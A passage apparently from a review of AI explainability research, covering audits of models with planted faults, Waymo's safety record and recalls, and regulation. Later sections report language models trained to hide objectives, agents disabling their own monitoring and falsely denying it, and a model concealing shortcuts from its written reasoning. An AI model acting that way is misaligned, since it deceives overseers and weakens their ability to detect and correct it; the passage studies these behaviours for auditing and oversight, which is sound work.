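On familiar tasks, the understandable ratings were no better than the trained language model, though they took far less computation to use once the ratings existed. They did better on unfamiliar questions, where the embeddings became worse than guessing. This is good evidence that describing tasks in general, understandable terms helps forecasts carry over to new cases.

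But those forecasts also got worse, especially for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. For GPT-4o, the AUC fell from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks. For o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, it fell from 0.853 to 0.710. Calibration held up better. On new benchmarks, o1's predicted and actual success differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points. An operator could have predicted fairly well how often o1 would fail, but much less well which questions it would fail on.

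Zhou and colleagues blame gaps in their collection, which doesn't cover every combination of demands and has too few questions hard enough for the best models. They propose harder questions and longer scales. The shortage of hard questions will return as models improve, because a test that a model almost always passes provides little evidence about where it fails. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same ratings to train programs that estimate a model's risk of error before it answers.

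### Whether an account of weaknesses is an explanation

Rieger and colleagues describe the AI as explainable when its users know its weakness, and Behzad and colleagues call their percentage for similar people an explanation. Kandul and colleagues distinguish explainability from predictability. They define explainability as a general understanding of how a system functions, and point out that someone could predict performance from past accuracy without that understanding.

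The stricter usage seems better here, because a percentage for similar people doesn't show why the model errs. A rule such as "ignore the AI on highways at night" is closer to an explanation because it describes how the system behaves in general, but it still gives no cause. The successes with weaknesses and rules are therefore evidence for telling people where a system fails, but not yet for explaining why.

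Ability profiles are harder to classify. Zhou and colleagues say that the profiles explain failures causally. But an ability on their scales is a summary of past successes, so attributing a failure to low ability partly repeats that the model tends to fail at such questions. A profile adds information when it correctly predicts results on a new task. It still describes behaviour, not mechanism, so two models that give the same answers in every test have the same profile, even if one contains a dormant fault like the one in Shakhovska and colleagues' theorem. The study did not test whether reading a profile helps people predict a model's failures. The best forecasts came from the random forest, which is too complicated for most people to follow.

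Knowing the cause of a weakness could still help with unfamiliar cases, where forecasts from past results are least reliable. A hospital might find from its records that the pneumonia model underestimates the risk to asthmatics. If its staff also knew that the error arose because intensive treatment had lowered asthmatics' death rate, they could suspect the same error for any other group that doctors treat with special care, before seeing any failures in that group.

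## Tests of explanations for finding and correcting harmful faults

Reading a model exposed the asthma rule, but nobody knows how many similar faults readers have missed in other models. To measure how well explanations reveal faults, an experimenter needs to know the model's faults in advance, and the surest way to know them is to plant them. For example, she could train one pneumonia model on ordinary records and another on records altered to make it underestimate the risk to diabetics. Auditors who don't know about the change would then examine both models, some with an explanation tool and some without.

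A useful tool should make auditors more likely to report the diabetes fault in the altered model, and no more likely to report faults in the sound one. The sound model is necessary because an auditor who reports everything as a fault will catch every planted one. Sarah Jabbour's experiment with biased models also used planted faults, but it measured whether clinicians diagnosed patients correctly, not whether they could identify the model's faults.

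### Cues that nobody suspects

Image classifiers often learn a *spurious cue*, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, introduced one by pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network labelled pictures of empty sky and bamboo as birds and dogs 97% of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds. Most of the 15 attribution methods they tested correctly highlighted the background.

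The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photos of dogs with a model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median ratings with three kinds of heatmap were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background. Most testers noticed that the heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended the model anyway.

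They were firmer about a model trained on mislabelled images, giving it median ratings of 1, 2 and 1. Most rejected it because they could see that its predictions were wrong. The heatmaps could hardly have helped them, since a network's heatmaps looked much the same whether it had learned the right or the wrong label for an image.

In that study, the heatmaps showed the cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the cue is missing from the images people inspect. They added a hospital's tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network learned to estimate bone age partly from the tag. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

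Suppose an engineer receives the network that relies on the tag. A heatmap of a tagged X-ray will highlight the tag, but she may not look at one unless she already suspects the problem. If she looks only at untagged X-rays, their heatmaps will differ somewhat from those of a sound network, but she has no sound network for comparison.

Other explanations also depend on what she already suspects. One method measures how strongly a network relies on a concept, but only after she names the concept. Another finds the training images that most influenced an output, and it can reveal the tag only if she asks about a tagged image. Even a correct suspicion is hard to confirm, because the heatmaps often highlighted the tag in networks that ignored it. The methods also had trouble with the blurred background when the researchers tested for it directly.

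The rule-based pneumonia model had no such problem, because a doctor could read all its rules and find the one about asthma without already suspecting it. Similarly, the heatmaps that helped people in the husky and wolf study came from photos in which the snow was visible.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings, on the same scale from 1 to 5:

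| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective against a cue that the user does not suspect. This is a little harsh, because even without a warning, the heatmaps lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4. But a neutral rating of 3 would not keep a faulty model off the market. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, published later in 2022, proposes a different way to score explanations in this situation, and according to its subtitle, some of them may be effective.

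### Giving reviewers a procedure

People may also miss a fault that an explanation does show, because they don't search the explanation systematically. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) adapted the US Army's after-action review, a structured debriefing, for use with AI. Their 65 participants, who had experience with strategy games but no training in AI, watched a program lose a simplified game of StarCraft II and looked for errors in its reasoning. A diagram showed some of the moves the program had considered, the situations it expected to result, and its estimated chances of winning.

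The researchers chose ten errors that the program had really made and exaggerated those that were too small to notice easily. In one, the program predicted that its opponent would gain two soldiers of a certain type in the next round, although the opponent's only building for producing them could make just one per round.

Both groups saw the same diagram. One group could search it freely. The other followed a procedure in which they had to finish each row before starting the next and write down what the program had done, why, and what they would change. The group that followed the procedure found an average of 2.3 of the ten errors, compared with 0.8 for the other group. People who followed it also reported about twice as many problems, and a larger share of their reports were correct (18%, compared with 12%).

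This is a large improvement from a change that requires only extra time. Participants still missed more than three quarters of the errors, and more than four in five of their reports were wrong. Because everyone had the diagram, the experiment shows that a procedure helps people use an explanation, but not how much the explanation contributed.

### Questioning a model systematically

An auditor can also look for faults by running the model on chosen cases, without seeing inside it. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested this on models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They trained eight models on data from a large clinical trial and made three faulty copies of each. The faults were of three kinds:

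- The model underestimates the risk for a group of patients, such as those over a certain age with a particular symptom.
- A known risk factor lowers the predicted risk, as asthma did in the pneumonia model.
- The risk jumps at an arbitrary point, for instance at a certain blood pressure.

The first kind of fault subtracted 1 from the logarithm of the odds. For the feverish 86-year-old, this would lower the predicted risk from about 30% to about 14%.

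The auditor was a language model, GPT-6 Astra, which could enter invented patients into each model and see the predictions. It examined each of the 32 models three times without knowing which were faulty. It found the planted fault in 69 of the 72 audits of faulty models, and listed it first in 68 of those 69. All three failures were on the same model, which contained the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

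False alarms were the main weakness. The auditor reported an average of ten problems in a faulty model and 17 in a sound one. Of the reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance. Most of these described something the model really did, but the effect was usually tiny, typically changing a risk of 30% to about 33%. Liu and Yang could not find the remaining 15% in the models at all. A hospital that received such a list would need a program to check each item before a person read it.

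Liu and Yang wrote an ordinary program that found all 24 faults. They knew which three kinds of fault it had to look for, but they had also named those kinds in their instructions to GPT-6 Astra, so neither result shows how well an auditor would find faults of an unexpected kind.

GPT-6 Astra also wrote a formula for each model that reproduced about 98% of the variation in the model's output, but the formulas had a median of 128 terms and were very hard to read. It did a second set of audits on two neural networks with access to their internal numbers, and its formulas were barely more accurate. This supports Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to answer questions about a model by running it. However, the stroke models have only 25 inputs, which makes them much easier to test this way than a language model.

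### Language models with hidden behaviour

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a contest that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, organized in 2025 to find a fault in a language model. The researchers trained the model to exploit errors in the programs that grade its answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective investigated the model, and three discovered it.

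Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat the search once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced them with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent investigated 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been trained not to admit it. The agent questioned each version in ordinary conversation, usually with one additional tool, and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

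Three of the tools work from outside the model and try to catch it off guard. One makes the model continue a piece of plain text instead of holding a conversation. Another makes it write the user's next message, and a third supplies the first words of its answer. The agent used these tools poorly by itself, so the researchers added versions in which a second language model wrote many different prompts. The table gives the average success rates of several tools:

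| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful audits (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Continuing plain text, many prompts | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's message, many prompts | 53.2 |
| Supplying the first words, many prompts | 51.6 |
| Summaries of standard test conversations | 30.9 |
| Changing internal activity to promote honesty | 22.3 |

None of the internal tools matched the best external ones. Their effect depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour. When the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had only mild training in concealment, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When the model had learned it from example conversations, the tools made almost no difference. After stronger training in concealment, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

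Some individual results were much better. One version of the model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with conversation alone. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, because the tool showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy. But it succeeded in 15 when the first words of the model's replies were supplied across many prompts.

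Another version gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No internal tool helped to reveal this. But when the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. The agent then succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour.

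Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce the right evidence without helping the agent using it. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder displayed features about the format of programming problems. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for cheating. The evidence was faithful to the model, but the agent did not understand it. A more capable agent might do better with the same evidence.

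Internal tools may also fail because the model's internal activity doesn't contain the relevant information. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep secrets. Internal tools extracted the secret more often than ordinary questioning did, but when an auditor asked about the secret directly, supplying the first words of the answer worked better than internal tools. The researchers explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its internal activity may contain no trace of it.

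### When a model explains itself falsely

In many comparisons of auditing tools, nobody knows how much auditors could have learned by simply asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled this by training 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions by known rules. Each decision came with ten facts, and the rule depended on one to four of them. In one illustration, the model violates a safety policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

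A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully. Another third learned to give a confident explanation based on facts that had no effect, and the rest learned no explanations. An auditing program then saw ten of a model's decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and predicted its decisions on other cases. These are the percentages of correct predictions:

| Information besides the ten decisions | Truthful explanations | No training in explanation | False explanations |
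|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanations | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

When the model explained its decisions truthfully, asking it for an explanation was the most effective method. When its explanations were false or absent, *relevance patching* raised accuracy by 4 or 5 percentage points. This method estimates how much each part of the input influenced the decision. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which is meant to map the steps of a computation, gave no reliable benefit in any of these cases.

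Zhong and colleagues examined why and found that relevance patching mostly responded to whether a fact affected the decision, while several of the other tools mostly responded to which fact it was. Those other tools can show that a network represents the level of oversight, but an auditor needs to know whether the decision depends on it. The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested had a similar weakness.

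When the explanations were false, relevance patching was right in 78.7% of cases, and a simple program that never looked inside the model was right in 78.5%. The program considered only decision rules of the right general form, so an auditor who already has a good idea of what kind of rule to expect may gain little from looking inside the model.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually create them with brief, narrow training, which can leave obvious traces in a network. Cywiński and colleagues found that this training had made the secret planted in one of their own models unrealistically easy to read from the model's internal activity.

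*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tests the problem directly by training the same behaviour into models by different methods. A tool that answers questions about a network's internal activity succeeded at very different rates on these models, although they all showed the behaviour equally strongly. Karvonen and colleagues consider it unclear whether the benefits of tools in planted-fault tests carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. The bias could also favour some external tools, because a model that has learned a behaviour from documents may reveal it when an auditor makes it write more such text.

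Some evidence comes from natural behaviour. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. A description that omits too much leads to a poor reconstruction, so training favours informative descriptions but doesn't require them to be true.

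Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a conversation as a test without saying so. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass the test and cause harm later. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so the researchers had no known answer to compare the finding with and checked it with independent methods. Agents with the tool were also better than agents without it at auditing a deliberately misaligned model, even when they could not see its training data. This result is more encouraging for internal tools than those from *AuditBench* and *Pando*, and it comes from a newer kind of tool.

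### From finding a fault to correcting it

Once somebody has found a fault, they may be able to correct it without further explanation. Adebayo and colleagues could have corrected their bird classifier by training it on birds and dogs in front of varied backgrounds, without knowing which parts of the network responded to the sky. Researchers who study internal mechanisms hope to make more precise corrections by changing only the part responsible for the fault. In the additive pneumonia model, they can do this simply by redrawing a curve.

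In a language model, it is much harder to know where to make the change. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that where researchers located a fact in the network did not predict where editing it worked. Even an accurate account of where a network stores a fact may therefore be a poor guide to changing it.

Another way to correct a model is *steering*, which strengthens or weakens a pattern in its internal activity while it runs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports one success, using 129 two-choice questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku had answered correctly. When a sentence before the question suggested that the user intended harm, the model's accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of chance. The researchers traced the wrong answers to an internal feature associated with refusal, which reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Weakening that one feature raised accuracy to 93%.

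The researchers correctly predicted the effect of a change, which is good evidence that they had found an important part of the mechanism. Anthropic presents the result as preliminary. It also shows that the same knowledge can make a model less safe, since the feature they weakened was helping the model withhold answers from people who said they meant harm.

Steering can also create new errors. In Sheshadri and colleagues' audits, models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Some researchers are trying to work out in advance which features are worth changing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether steering with it will change the model's behaviour.

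### What Anthropic's interpretability team now works on

Few groups have invested as much in explaining language models as Anthropic's interpretability team. It used to aim mainly to understand fully how neural networks work, by dividing them into understandable components and describing how these interact. Such a full understanding has proved difficult to achieve. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months.

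Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and towards specific problems, with experiments to measure progress. These announcements are judgements about where to spend effort and don't prove that full explanation is impossible, but they deserve weight because the people making them had good reason to want the original programme to succeed.

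Lindsey thinks looking inside models is at least as important as before. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of what it does. Some models have also attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. A partial explanation can be enough to answer such questions. For example, an investigator who wants to know whether a model had represented an action as forbidden doesn't need to explain the rest of the network.

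Tools that translate internal activity into words have made the most progress. Anthropic already uses them as a basis for monitoring its deployed models, but its team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main protection against misbehaviour.

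## Evidence from systems in use

Companies already run AI systems that nobody fully understands, so they have had to find ways to anticipate and limit harm. Their experience involves real stakes, which most of the experiments lacked, but it has no comparison group. For example, nobody runs two identical fleets of driverless cars and gives explanation tools to the engineers of only one. A system's record therefore can't prove whether explanations helped. These cases can still show which methods people relied on to predict or stop a system's behaviour, and where those methods failed.

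### Driverless cars on city streets

Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, carries passengers in cars with no driver. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, these cars had covered 271.3 million miles and had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That works out at about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020. Crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody were 95% rarer. These are the figures for some types of injury crash, whoever was at fault:

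| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

An insurer or a city official can use this record to anticipate harm without knowing how the software works. Durán and Jongsma call this kind of evidence a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear. *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Much of the remaining risk therefore seems to come from the drivers behind them.

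The IIHS study matters because its figures do not come from Waymo. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, almost the same as Waymo's estimate. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the reduction was 68%. That reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

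The researchers could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because US law requires companies to report their crashes but not their miles, and no other company publishes its driverless mileage. Anticipating failures from experience requires knowing how often nothing went wrong, and regulators do not have that count for Waymo's competitors. The researchers also had to read crash reports one by one to decide which crashes a person would have reported to the police, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow.

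Even Waymo's record has gaps. It combines many versions of the software because each has driven too few miles to assess separately, so a fault introduced by the latest update could go unnoticed for some time. It covers only cities without appreciable snow, and it excludes freeways because Waymo had driven too little on them. It also does not yet include enough miles for a separate estimate of fatal crashes.

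### Closed freeways

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a freeway construction zone, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted its freeway service while engineers worked on the problem, according to Quartz (2026). On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a lane closure. Waymo then recalled its 3,871 cars to update their software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, states that every car capable of driving itself had the update by 29 June.

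The freeway service resumed, and on 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it from 11 November, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets but kept its cars on city streets.

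The ban is consistent with the crash record because the regulator acted on near misses, whereas injury counts can reveal a hazard only after it has hurt people. Waymo said that its cars hit nothing on Route 101 and that nobody was hurt, so the incident would not have affected its injury figures even if they had included freeways.

Failure rates in rare situations are also hard to estimate from experience. Suppose a fleet has met n closed ramps and handled all of them properly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 closed ramps without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a fleet that meets 500 closed ramps a month would drive into about five of them. Hundreds of millions of miles on ordinary streets do little to reduce this uncertainty, because very few of those miles involve a closed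 ramp.

An explanation might have helped here, since knowing the cause of a failure can indicate where else to expect it. According to The Washington Times (2026), the filing attributed the failure to the cars wrongly prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway dangers "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". A car with the first fault notices the closure but treats something else as more urgent, while a car with the second doesn't notice it. The "and/or" may mean that both faults occurred, or that the engineers could not tell which did. The update was supposed to fix both, but the cars drove into a closure again less than five months later. The public record doesn't show whether the diagnosis was wrong, the repair was inadequate or the November incidents had a new cause.

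Other recalls point to a possible wider pattern, though nobody has shown that the incidents share a cause. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on before the bus had withdrawn its stop signals. School buses, lane closures and police slowdowns all involve a temporary instruction that overrides the normal rules of the road. Somebody who had noticed this in the spring might have tested the cars on police slowdowns before November, but the pattern is easier to see afterwards. A recall in May does not fit it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping.

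### Passengers, remote operators and investigators

Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, argue that explanations can make driverless cars safer as well as more popular. They focus mainly on end-to-end systems, in which a single network turns camera images into steering and braking. An older design has separate modules for perception, planning and control, so engineers can more easily trace an error to its source, but errors in one module carry over into the next. Atakishiyev and colleagues use case studies to show how explanations could help, but they concede that automotive researchers had not rigorously explored the safety benefits.

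How useful an explanation is depends on who receives it. A passenger in the back of a driverless car cannot take the wheel. One passenger told reporters that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a merge near the closure in May, so he could tell something was wrong without an explanation. A message about orange cones might have calmed or alarmed him, but he could have done little in response except call for help.

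A backup driver usually has only a few seconds to take over, according to Atakishiyev and colleagues. In that time, a driver can use a warning and perhaps the location of the danger, much as the factory workers in Senoner and colleagues' study used a highlighted spot on a circuit board. Few people could work out from a heatmap that quickly what the network had misread.

Waymo's cars can request help from a remote employee in confusing situations. The employee has more time than a backup driver and could benefit from knowing how the car has interpreted the scene. But this works only if the car detects that it needs help. A car that recognizes a closure but is responding to another hazard might request help, while one that has not recognized the closure has nothing to prompt a request. After the spring incidents, Waymo also introduced measures to identify when a car may be entering a construction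 zone that was planned in advance. These measures can protect a car that does not recognize the cones, if they supply the locations of the closures.

Investigators are in the best position to use explanations because, unlike a passenger or a backup driver, they can check an explanation before anyone relies on it. They have recordings, they can rerun the software on the same scene with the cones moved or removed, and they can spend weeks on the analysis.

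Organizations in other industries seem to have reached a similar division of labour. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* describes a 2020 study of 20 organizations that used explanation methods. Most used them internally to help engineers check whether a model made sense and look for spurious correlations. Few gave explanations to users, partly because of privacy risks and partly because good explanations were hard to produce in real time. The study is old and relies on interviews, so it shows what organizations found practical but not whether the engineers' checks prevented any harm.

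### Language models that weaken or evade monitoring

Operators of language-model agents can no longer assume, as operators of driverless cars can, that the system will not try to hide its mistakes. ABC News (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reports two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October. In both, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents tried too hard to finish their tasks, but it had no satisfying explanation.

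The missing explanation matters because what the agents will do next depends on the cause. If they were only over-persistent, they should also remove obstacles unrelated to monitoring, and clearer instructions might stop them. If they were avoiding oversight, clearer instructions might just teach them to avoid it more carefully. The false denial also shows the danger of asking the agent to explain its own behavior. Self-explanations helped observers in Mayne and colleagues' tests, but those models had no obvious reason to mislead anyone.

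OpenAI has relied on measures that do not require explaining how a model works. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs with no live internet connection, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

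These measures limit what an agent can do regardless of its reasons, which is very useful when nobody knows those reasons. But someone has to notice a problem before ordering a halt, and the agents in the October cases had weakened the monitoring that would help people notice. An agent can also do a lot in 35 seconds. Cutting off internet access is more reliable during training, but an agent whose job is to work online needs that access.

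Many developers monitor agents by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. This reasoning is a type of self-explanation, and it works as a warning only while the model keeps writing down what it is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model had become more honest.

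This is unusually direct evidence about an explanation in practical use, because Google could compare what the model wrote with what it did. Training had made the explanations look better but had also made them less faithful. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The result shows that a developer can damage this source of warnings without intending to. It comes from a single run, and most of the shortcuts were still visible after the penalty, so it doesn't show that written reasoning is useless.

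Visible reasoning may be becoming a weaker source of warnings. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve difficult problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals. It adds that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team takes a similar view of its own tools.

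### Low risk because of limited ability

An outside reviewer can judge AI models to be low-risk even if nobody can fully explain or monitor them. In October 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent one.

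METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that METR had seen but Anthropic withheld from the public version also suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence indicated.

Limited ability is a good reason to expect no catastrophe, because it requires predicting only what a model could achieve, not what it will try to do. But this reason no longer holds once models become more capable, which is when an explanation of why they behave well would be most valuable. METR's review is also a warning about trusting an evaluation. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, extrinsic trust is warranted only if an unsafe model would have failed the evaluation, and METR doubted that it would have.

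### What regulators and assessors ask for

The EU's AI Act addresses operators' needs mainly in Articles 13 and 14. Article 14 gives the people who oversee a high-risk system powers such as disregarding its output or stopping it. Article 13 requires developers to make the system transparent enough for operators to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and which foreseeable circumstances could make it dangerous or less accurate. Where appropriate, they must also describe its performance for particular groups of people. They must include information that helps explain individual outputs only "where applicable".

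Most of this describes where the system fails, and that kind of description helped people in Rieger and colleagues' experiments. A hospital could learn from such instructions that the pneumonia model underestimates the risk to asthmatics, without an explanation of any patient's score. Neither article applies before December 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether they reduce harm.

*Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), guidance from the American, Canadian and British regulators, asks manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance "and, when available, logic". Regulators can therefore approve a device even if nobody can explain its logic.

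The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) distinguishes explanations by audience. Pilots and other users need understandable information during operation, with detail and timing suited to the situation. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need a more thorough account before or after the flight, supported by recorded data. This division seems sensible, because a pilot with seconds to react can't use the detailed explanation that an investigator has months to study.

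Companies increasingly bring such evidence together in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo divides possible hazards into categories, sets criteria for each, and, before release, collects evidence that the system meets them. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases. An explanation of how the system works can form part of the argument, alongside test results and limits on what the system may do. But the strength of a safety case depends on how well its list of hazards and its tests cover what can go wrong. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeways even though the company had such a process in place.

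In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that experts should verify and certify the performance of opaque models instead of trying to explain them to users after the fact. They distinguish trust, a psychological confidence that often comes from familiarity, from reliance, which rests on consistent performance that people can verify. They accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging. The Waymo record supports their proposal on ordinary streets, where there is plenty of performance to verify, but less so on closed freeways, where the cars had passed the company's checks and the regulator needed to know whether they would fail again.

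### Explanations for contesting a decision

Performance figures are little use to a person whom an AI system has already treated unfairly. An applicant whose loan a bank's model has rejected needs to know why, so that she can point out a mistake or show that the reason was illegal. Knowing that the model is right 90% of the time does not help her do this.

Article 86 of the AI Act addresses this need for people subject to decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, for example in lending, hiring or education. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision from the organization that made it. The starting date is less clear than for the other two articles. Article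 86 belongs to a part of the Act that has applied since August 2026, but it depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, which apply only from December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can use it before then.

An operator needs an explanation before the harm occurs, and it has to improve her forecast of the system's performance. It can do this without being faithful, like Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlights. An explanation for the applicant comes afterwards and concerns a single decision. It doesn't need to help her predict anything, but it must be true, because a false one would lead her to dispute the wrong point. The bank has an interest in how she responds, so it might choose a true explanation that leaves out the illegal reason, like the bank in Martens and colleagues' example.

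A person who objects to an algorithm's decision also needs someone with the power to change it. In 2020, students in England learned that an algorithm had calculated their exam grades partly from their schools' past results, which favoured rich schools. The rule was simple enough for them to understand and object to, and after protests the government withdrew the grades. The students did not need to predict the algorithm's output for any particular student. In Wisconsin, a court sentenced Eric Loomis with the help of a risk score whose calculation was secret. He argued that the secrecy prevented him from challenging the score, but the state's supreme court held that its use had not violated his right to due process.
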